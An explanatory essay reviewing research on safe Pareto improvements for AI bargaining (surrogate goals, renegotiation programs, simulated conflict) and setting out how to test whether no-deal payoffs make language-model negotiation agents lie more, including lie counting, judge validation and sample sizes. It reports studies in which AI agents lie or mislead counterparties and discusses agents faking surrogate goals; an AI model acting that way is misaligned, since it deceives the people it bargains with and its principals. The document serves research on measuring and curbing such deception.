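*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) shows how safe Pareto improvements could make failure to agree less harmful without changing the bargain. These improvements leave all agents better off whatever their original strategies. Typically, the agents make the same demands and concessions as before, but a milder outcome follows if they fail to agree.

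An agreement to split everything equally would not be safe in this sense, because an agent that expected 70 of 100 points would end up with less. A safe improvement does not require anyone to predict who would have won or to decide what is fair. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the idea to designers, who can sometimes show that one set of rules is better than another without predicting how people will play under either.

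### Keeping the incentives the same

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how to make a bad outcome milder without changing anyone's incentives. Their example is a version of chicken in which player 2 can also concede, which gives 8 points to player 1 and none to player 2. Player 2 would never concede, because it always does better by swerving.

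Before acting, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. They have already committed to real actions and payments for each combination. For example, if player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and receives 3 points from player 1. If both write "dare", they really crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

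The table compares this token game with the original and with an invented version that softens only the crash.

| Choices (player 1, player 2) | Original game | Only the crash softened | Token game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Daring pays if the chance that the other dares is below | 16.7% | 40% | 16.7% |

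Making only the crash less harmful makes daring attractive even when the risk of a crash is much higher. The token game instead changes every payoff to half its original value plus 2.5 points, so whichever choice was better before is still better. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that players will play both games the same way. This is plausible for agents that compare payoffs, but less certain for language models that react to how a prompt describes the situation.

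The method is harder to apply when agents divide 100 points, because every deal already hands out all the points, so only the failure outcome can be improved. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the agents sell an outside investor a contract whose value depends on the result of the token game. In the example with payoffs of 50 and −50, the agents could commit to make the equal deal even when their talks fail, and then each pay the investor 100 points. Failure would still leave each with −50. If the investor expects a 10% failure rate, it can pay each agent 10 points in advance and break even. Every outcome is then 10 points better for each agent, and each expects 50 points. But the investor would lose points if the agents already knew how to avoid failing.

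### Simulated conflict

Agents can also commit to their original bargaining strategies. Suppose that failure leads to a lawsuit over 100 points, in which each side has a 50% chance of winning and legal costs of 100 points. Each side expects 50 − 100 = −50. A mock trial with the same odds would reduce each side's costs to 50 points, so failure would be worth 0.

1. Before the talks, each agent commits to bargain as if failure meant a real lawsuit. It also commits to accept the result of a mock trial if the other agent has made the same commitments.
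2. The agents negotiate. They make the same demands and concessions as before, so they still fail 10% of the time.
3. If they fail, they hold the mock trial.
4. The loser gives up the 100 points without going to court.

Each agent now expects 45 points instead of 40. A lottery would do even less harm. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties that would otherwise go to war over territory but could instead hold a lottery, with each having the same chance of getting the territory as in the war.

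Both sides can benefit from replacing a lawsuit with a free coin toss, even if they disagree about the odds of winning in court. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, it expects 70 − 100 = −30 from the lawsuit and 50 from the coin toss. But each may insist on a lottery that favours it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, warns in its 2026 research agenda that agents could recreate the dispute they were trying to avoid if they insist on different safe improvements.

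### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal redirects threats towards something the agent's principal does not care about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative adverts about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market, and Bob's AI agent responds for him.

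1. Before Alice makes any threat, Bob gives his agent the additional goal of preventing her from burning $100 of her own money. The agent cares about this as much as about preventing the adverts.
2. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. The threat is just as likely to work and would cost her the same to carry out.
3. If the agent gives in, Bob leaves the market, as he would have before.
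4. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100 but Bob's business is unharmed.

Alice gains as much from threats as she would if they set the disagreement point, but carrying them out no longer hurts Bob. A commitment never to give in, by contrast, would harm her. To give Alice a reason to switch to threatening the new goal, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the agent care slightly more about that goal. For instance, if a threat to burn $95 works as well as a threat to spend $100 on adverts, Alice saves $5 whenever she carries out the threat.

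Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 101 scenarios. Each scenario had an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. The researchers wanted the models to give in to the money-burning threat as often as they had originally given in to the ordinary one.

Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked much less well than training on example responses or using a three-step procedure. In that procedure, the model checks for a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version. Each step uses a separate prompt, so the prompt for the response doesn't reveal that the real threat is harmless to the user. That information might make the model less likely to give in. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects on other tasks.

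These results show that a model can imitate its earlier responses, but the experiment did not test whether anyone making threats would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to targeting it. The models' original responses were also a poor guide to sensible bargaining, because in early trials even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as frequently as to real ones. The researchers had to change the prompt as a result.

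### What renegotiation can guarantee

An improvement that benefits everyone if they all adopt it might still be a bad choice for one agent, for example if others respond by demanding more. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied when each agent would choose to adopt one. In their model, each party submits a program that can read the other's source code. A renegotiation program has an original bargaining plan and works as follows:

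1. If the other program does not renegotiate, follow the original plan.
2. If it does, work out what the two original plans would lead to.
3. If another outcome would be better for both sides, compare the improvements that each program would accept.
4. Carry out an improvement that both accept. If there is none, keep the original outcome.

Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 points to one principal and 1 to the other, and the second slot reverses these payoffs. The third is worth 1 point to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. With renegotiation programs, the assistants could fall back on the third slot.

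DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each party gets at least the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that is 1 point. If the parties are dividing 100 points, an efficient deal can give either party as little as 0, so the guarantee raises a no-deal payoff of −50 to at least 0.

The guarantee goes no further because a better fallback could reward refusal. Suppose agent 1 demands 80 points but would accept an equal split if the talks failed. Agent 2 would get 20 points by agreeing and 50 by refusing, so it would refuse. If the fallback gave agent 2 nothing, agent 2 would do better to accept the 20 points. Further rounds of renegotiation may add almost nothing, because both agents may offer only tiny improvements until the last round if each expects the other to concede nearly everything then.

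The agents do not have to predict each other correctly, but the proof does make other demanding assumptions:

- Both parties know all the possible actions and payoffs.
- They choose their programs independently, and each program can read the other exactly.
- Each party is certain that the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for accepting the fallback outcomes needed for the guarantee.
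- If two programs have the same expected payoff, a party chooses the one that is more open to renegotiation.
- They use the same rule to choose among improvements that both accept, and adding outcomes that are at least as good for both cannot make either worse off.

The assumption about punishment is plausible if agent 1 withholds the fallback from any agent that bargains harder because of the offer, since agent 2 would then lose the fallback by demanding more. But the program in the proof makes the offer unconditionally. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three authors worked, acknowledges that this invites exploitation and that the program needs reworking. Making the offer conditional looks like a simple solution, but the group has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

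### Whether agents can verify each other's commitments

If Alice doubts that Bob's agent cares about burned money, she will threaten to run the adverts instead. Reading the agent's code may not settle her doubts, because a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that are hard to interpret.

Renegotiation also requires agents to verify what would have happened under different circumstances. Agent 1 may be able to see that agent 2 demands 60 points, but it also needs to know whether agent 2 would have demanded the same from an agent that refused to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk is investigating whether surrogate goals could avoid this problem. If Bob delegates all the bargaining to an agent with a surrogate goal, others might need to verify only that its goal has changed.

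*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that are easier to check because parties can verify them afterwards. In the token game, both players can see what is written on the papers and whether each player then takes the promised action. Being able to check deters cheating only if breaking a promise has consequences.

The ability to make binding commitments can cause negotiations to fail. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a resource before either can see the other's commitment. Each could instead promise to back down if the demands conflict, but then the other would have a reason to demand more.

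DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) models agents that can make commitments at different times and choose when to learn about each other's commitments. This is more realistic than having both agents submit complete programs independently. According to the group's agenda, unpublished work suggests that the main argument for renegotiation still holds in this setting, but the researchers still need to check this more precisely.

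### Whether agents would still bargain as before

Even agents that keep their commitments might choose tougher strategies from the start because they expect failure to be mild. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. It considers two conditions that could prevent this:

- Participation independence: an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had not joined the arrangement.
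- Foreknowledge independence: an agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the other side would not join.

Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the other side would stay out. It meets the first condition but not the second. If such demands raise the failure rate in the opening example from 10% to 25%, each agent expects 37.5 points with the milder outcome. If the other side does not join, failure is still worth −50 and each expects only 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 50 = 25 points.

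The Center on Long-Term Risk has not settled whether both conditions are necessary. One possible safeguard is to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining decisions, and then let the agent with that goal set the demands. Because the agent cares about burned money, it has no reason to take threats less seriously. If Bob set the demands himself, he would know the new threats could not hurt him and might tell the agent to refuse everything.

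### What private information changes

The guarantee from renegotiation assumes that both sides know all the payoffs, but an agent's alternatives are often private. DiGiovanni's 2026 model also leaves out private information and assumes commitments are fully credible. DiGiovanni expects relaxing these assumptions would not fundamentally change the case for safe Pareto improvements, but does not prove this.

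Private information could matter when conflict is simulated. If only agent 1 knows how strong its evidence is, it has a reason to exaggerate. If exaggerating raised its chance of winning the mock trial from 50% to 60%, it would gain 10 points whenever the talks fail, or an average of 1 point per negotiation if 10% of talks fail. A real court might expose the exaggeration, so a mock trial may be less accurate than a real one.

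Surrogate goals may need less information. Bob does not have to know how likely Alice is to threaten him or how strong her position is. But he needs to know roughly how much she would lose by carrying out the original threat, so that his agent responds the same way to a threat that would make her lose as much.

### What follows for deception

The theory of safe Pareto improvements deals with costly conflict and incompatible demands, not lying. If the agents bargain as before, their reasons to lie stay the same. In the earlier 100-point example, raising both no-deal payoffs from −50 to 0 alone increased the highest added risk of no deal worth taking for a lie that would gain 10 points from about 5% to 9%. A safe Pareto improvement would keep agents behaving as if that risk limit were still 5%, so it could avoid an increase in lying but would not reduce it.

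Raising the payoff for failure would limit the harm from lies that destroy a deal. If a deal is worth 50 points to each agent, a lie that causes an impasse leaves the honest agent 100 points worse off when failure is worth −50, but only 50 points worse off when it is worth 0.

The arrangement also gives agents new things to lie about. An agent might claim a surrogate goal it does not have, exaggerate its strength before a simulated conflict, or misstate what it would have demanded without the arrangement. Bargaining as if failure were still worth −50 is not in itself misrepresentation, because both sides know the actual outcome would be milder.

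## Testing the effect of a no-deal payoff on AI agents

Experiments have not yet shown whether worse no-deal payoffs make AI agents lie more or less. Anyone choosing a no-deal payoff can test this by running the agents they plan to use through the same negotiations at several payoffs. The design below is illustrative, as are all numbers that do not come from a named study.

### Which payoffs to vary

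Suppose two agents have 100 points to divide in half of the scenarios and 60 in the other half. Each agent's no-deal payoff is either 10 or 40. The design varies each agent's payoff separately because theory predicts that a low no-deal payoff gives an agent more to hide and lets its opponent bluff with less risk.

| Condition | No-deal payoffs (agent 1, agent 2) | Surplus with 100 points | Surplus with 60 points |
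|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | (10, 10) | 80 | 40 |
| Only agent 1 high | (40, 10) | 50 | 10 |
| Only agent 2 high | (10, 40) | 50 | 10 |
| Both high | (40, 40) | 20 | No agreement zone |
| Control: both low, plus 30 points for each agent in every outcome | (40, 40) | 80 | 40 |

Each condition should have a public and a private version. In the public version, both agents know both no-deal payoffs, so they have little reason to lie about them. In the private version, each agent knows its own payoff and knows that the other's is either 10 or 40. Those two possibilities should stay the same in the first four conditions, because changing them with the real payoff would also change what the agents believe about each other. A larger test could make only one agent's payoff private, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues did with reservation prices.

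Every scenario should appear in every condition, and the agents should take turns playing each role and moving first. Before the first run, the tester should also decide which comparison matters most and how to treat incomplete runs, as Ali (2026) did in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*.

### When fewer deals are possible

Raising both no-deal payoffs from 10 to 40 rules out every deal the agents would otherwise have accepted, because they have only 60 points to divide.

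Agreement rates should cover only scenarios that have an agreement zone in all the conditions compared, which here are the 100-point scenarios. Otherwise, the rate can fall even when agents bargain as well as before. For example, if agents reach a deal in 90% of the negotiations that have an agreement zone and in none of the others, their overall agreement rate falls from 90% to 45% when both no-deal payoffs rise to 40, because the 60-point scenarios no longer have an agreement zone. The 60-point scenarios with two high payoffs instead show whether agents refuse when they should, since any deal there is an error.

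No design can change the no-deal payoff while keeping the surplus constant. For an agent that maximises its payoff, lowering the no-deal payoff by 30 points is equivalent to making every deal worth 30 points more. The test measures the effect of having more to lose by failing to agree.

An impasse can also occur without anyone refusing a good offer. In one of Ali's games, three agents voted on a plan for the groups they represented. If any of them voted no, the groups got 41, 42 and 42 points. The second agent asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first agent proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second agent was right to vote no, because the proposed plan would have left its group 9 points worse off than no deal, but all three groups missed out on the plan it had asked for, which would have given each of them more than no deal did.

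In Ali's final experiment, the agents approved all 37 proposals that benefited everyone and vetoed all 83 that would have hurt one group, so every failure was due to the proposal rather than the vote. The experiment tested only one model choosing among four plans, but testers of any negotiation should record whether each refused offer was better for the refusing agent than no deal. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the agreement rate rose because agents accepted more good offers or because they made more of them.

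### Separating incentives from wording

Agents may react to a number in the prompt without considering what it means for their payoff. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated ten terms of a car purchase. The final agreements depended much more on the first price either side proposed than on how much the agents valued each term.

The control in the last row of the table tests for such effects. Its prompt sets both no-deal payoffs to 40, as when both are high, but also makes every deal worth 30 points more to each agent. In the private version, the other agent's possible no-deal payoffs become 40 and 70. An agent that maximises its expected payoff should behave as it does when both no-deal payoffs are 10, so any difference is an effect of wording.

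For example, suppose agents lie in 40% of negotiations when both payoffs are low, 36% in the control and 30% when both are high. Of the 10-point fall, about 4 points would come from the wording and 6 from the incentive.

Adding an explanation or a reminder in only one condition causes a similar problem. Ali first gave some proposers a count of how many groups each plan would benefit and a reminder that all three had to approve. Deals that benefited everyone rose from 1 to 37 out of 60, but either the count or the reminder could have caused the increase. In a second experiment, all proposers got the reminder and only some got the count. Deals that benefited everyone still rose with the count, from 6 to 31 out of 60.

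Repeating part of the test with different phrasing is also worthwhile. Zaman and colleagues reworded each instruction in their bargaining game in two ways. The instructions had a similar effect on lying in all three versions, and the largest effect was 1.21 times the smallest.

### Adding a penalty for lying

A bad no-deal payoff deters a lie only if the lie might prevent a deal. A separate penalty for lying shows whether agents take that risk into account. Zaman and colleagues could penalise lies because each agent in their game formally states how much it values the tokens, so the software can check the statement exactly. They combined each penalty with five sets of instructions and three levels of inequality between the agents' values, which let them estimate the effect of each separately.

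At the highest penalty, the five models that reason before answering almost stopped lying. According to one figure caption, the main influence in this game was the instructions, not the penalty, but this is inconsistent with the study's results. The paper calls two of the models GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro but lists their technical identifiers as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so it is unclear which versions the researchers tested.

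In four other tasks, the researchers only told agents how they would measure performance, and this had little effect. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Still, a tester should state the no-deal payoff as a number in the scoring rules rather than warn that failure would be "very bad".

The same kind of penalty could work in the 100-point test if each agent declared its no-deal payoff on a form before the talks. If the software checks half of the declarations and deducts 6 points for each false one it finds, lying becomes 3 points worse on average. If a false declaration adds 10 percentage points to the risk of impasse, lowering the liar's no-deal payoff from 40 to 10 also makes lying 3 points worse, other things equal. Agents that weigh both risks correctly should respond about equally to the penalty and the lower payoff. If they respond much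 more to the penalty, they are probably underestimating the risk of impasse.

### Finding out which agent caused a failure

When two language models fail to agree, it can be hard to tell which was responsible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoid this problem in TERMS-Bench by replacing one model with a simulator. The simulated buyer or seller has a reservation price, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. These make up its type, which the researchers can see but the tested agent cannot.

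The simulator uses fixed rules with some randomness to decide whether to accept, leave or make a counteroffer. A language model then puts the decision into words but cannot change it. The simulator never accepts a deal that is worse for it than no deal, and it leaves early only if several rounds have passed and the current offer is worse for it than no deal. Each tested agent goes through the same 1,800 negotiations, with the same hidden types and random draws, so differences in results come from the agents.

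To find out why an agent does badly, the researchers repeat negotiations and give it more information, first how likely each possible type is given what has happened so far, and then the actual type. If the agent does much better once it knows the type, uncertainty was the problem, but if it still does badly, it cannot make good use of what it knows. Even when GPT-4o-mini knew the type, 98% of its shortfall against a near-optimal strategy remained, compared with almost none for Claude Opus 4.7.

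A third of the negotiations have no agreement zone. In these, Zhang and colleagues count both the bad deals and the times an agent says that no deal is possible and leaves. An agent that runs out of rounds also avoids a bad deal, but it may not have understood that it should refuse.

TERMS-Bench could be a good basis for the missing experiment. Its general framework includes a no-deal payoff for each side, but the published version sets both to zero. The simulator's decisions depend on prices, time and the agent's concessions, not on what the agent claims about its alternatives, so lying about them neither helps nor hurts the agent. To test whether lying helps, a researcher would have to add a rule for when the simulator treats a claim as true, and then check the results with pairs of AI agents.

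### Counting lies

The tester knows each agent's payoffs and can compare them with what the agent says. The tester needs to count false statements, misleading true statements and silence separately. On Miceli-Barone and colleagues' honesty scale, an average of 1 could mean that every agent made misleading true statements (1), or that half of them lied (0) and half said nothing (2). Separate counts would show whether a new no-deal payoff made agents stay silent instead of lying.

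An agent can state a false number without deceiving the other agent. In one of Zaman and colleagues' negotiations, the agents' true values were 1 and 80, and there was no penalty for lying. The first agent told the second that its value was below 10. The second then suggested that both state 80, which would split the tokens equally, and they did. The software counted the first agent's statement of 80 as a lie, although the second agent knew it was false. Whoever classifies the statements should therefore also record whether they could have misled the listener.

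The deception rate should include negotiations that end without a deal, because a lie may be the reason they failed. Suppose agents lie in 100 of 200 negotiations, and 50 of those 100 fail, compared with 10 of the 100 honest ones. The deception rate is then 50% across all negotiations but only 36% (50 of 140) among those that end in a deal. Counting only deals can also overstate deception, if lying makes a deal more likely. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), allowing buyers to deceive raised the deal rate by 10.62 percentage points.

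The share of negotiations with at least one false statement is a good main measure. The number of lies per message is also useful, because changing the no-deal payoff may lengthen talks and give agents more opportunities to lie.

### Checking the judge

Reading thousands of transcripts takes people too long, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Zhu and colleagues gave their judge the transcript and both sides' private instructions. It had to quote each lie and explain why it was false. They chose and tested the judge as follows:

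1. Two people practised with the scoring guide and then independently counted lies in 96 transcripts, drawn equally from three scenarios and two agent set-ups. They did not see any model's scores.
2. Eight language models from six companies scored the same transcripts without knowing which models had negotiated.
3. The researchers picked the model whose counts best matched the average of the two people's counts. GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.755, while DeepSeek-V3 managed only 0.213. The two people's own counts had a correlation of 0.64.
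4. The researchers checked whether judges favoured models from their own company. Grok found 0.078 fewer lies per message in Grok models' transcripts than other judges would suggest, while the GPT judges found 0.063 more in those of GPT models. Leaving out such scores moved no model by more than two places in the ranking.

GPT-5's correlation may be slightly too high because the researchers used the same transcripts to choose the judge and to report its accuracy. A high correlation also does not prove that the judge's count of lies is right, since a judge that counted twice as many lies as people did could still have a correlation of 1.

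Researchers testing no-deal payoffs should check a sample from every condition to see how often the judge misses lies and how often it reports lies where there are none. The judge needs to see the payoffs, so it cannot be blind to the condition. If it makes more mistakes at one payoff than at another, the results could show an effect that does not exist.

If the judge's error rates are the same in every condition, a real effect looks smaller than it is. Suppose the judge flags 80% of negotiations with a lie and 10% of those without one. If the true share of negotiations with a lie falls from 40% to 30%, the measured share falls only from 38% to 31%.

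### How many negotiations to run

Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in lying from 40% to 30%, using the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The number of negotiations needed in each condition is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7)/(0.4 − 0.3)² = 353.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance standard and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A slightly more exact formula gives about 355 negotiations per condition. With only 100 per condition, the chance of detecting the fall is about 32%. With the imperfect judge, the tester would need about 720 per condition.

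A tester needs even more negotiations to show that the no-deal payoff matters more in private than in public. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two effects takes about 710 negotiations in each of the four conditions, even if the judge makes no errors.

These figures assume independent negotiations. Repeats of one scenario count for less because whatever makes an agent lie in the first run, such as the product or the description of its role, is likely to do so again. If each scenario runs m times and the correlation between its runs is r, the number of negotiations is worth only

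total number/(1 + (m − 1) × r).

Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran ten scenarios eight times each in every condition, with new reservation prices each time. If results from the same scenario had a correlation of 0.1, the 80 negotiations in each condition would give about as much information as 47 independent ones, or only 10 if every run of a scenario had the same result. Zaman and colleagues' 5,400 bargaining runs also reused the same cases, with only 15 pairs of values among them.

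New scenarios are therefore better than repeats. Miceli-Barone and colleagues released 4,561 scenarios, more than enough to avoid repeating any within a condition. Using the same scenarios in every condition also helps, because differences between scenarios then largely cancel out. Ali used this approach and treated each game as a single observation. With the reminder in both versions, 26 games produced a deal that benefited everyone only in the version where the proposer saw the count, and one game did so only in the version where the proposer did not see it.

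### Signs of a bad test

A test can measure little about agreement if nearly every negotiation ends in a deal. Twelve of the 13 models in TERMS-Bench agreed in at least 95.1% of negotiations where a deal acceptable to both sides was possible, so a worse no-deal payoff could hardly have raised their rates. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest agreement rate, 99.9%, but got only 52% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed in 99.3% and got 69%. Researchers can run a small trial first to see whether they need fewer rounds or a smaller surplus to produce more failures.

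An agent that accepts deals worth less than its no-deal payoff suggests that it is not acting on that payoff, so changing the payoff may have no effect. Ali used 24 decisions to screen models for this problem. To pass, a model had to get at least 23 right and reject all six losing offers that its vote could block. One smaller model got 22 right and did not take part. Screening should cover every model in the test, since *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that more capable models were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

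The absence of deals worse than walking away is reassuring only if such deals were possible. Cosentino and colleagues set each agent's no-deal payoff equal to the payoff from its worst possible contract, so no contract within its permitted range could leave it worse off than walking away.

A prompt that tells an agent to reach a deal also spoils the test, because the agent may follow that instruction instead of comparing offers with its no-deal payoff. One of Zaman and colleagues' five instructions was "Your goal is to reach an agreement with the counterparty." It could not affect the agreement rate in their game because the software always divided the tokens. A test of no-deal payoffs should instead give every agent the goal of earning as many points as possible, with or without a deal.
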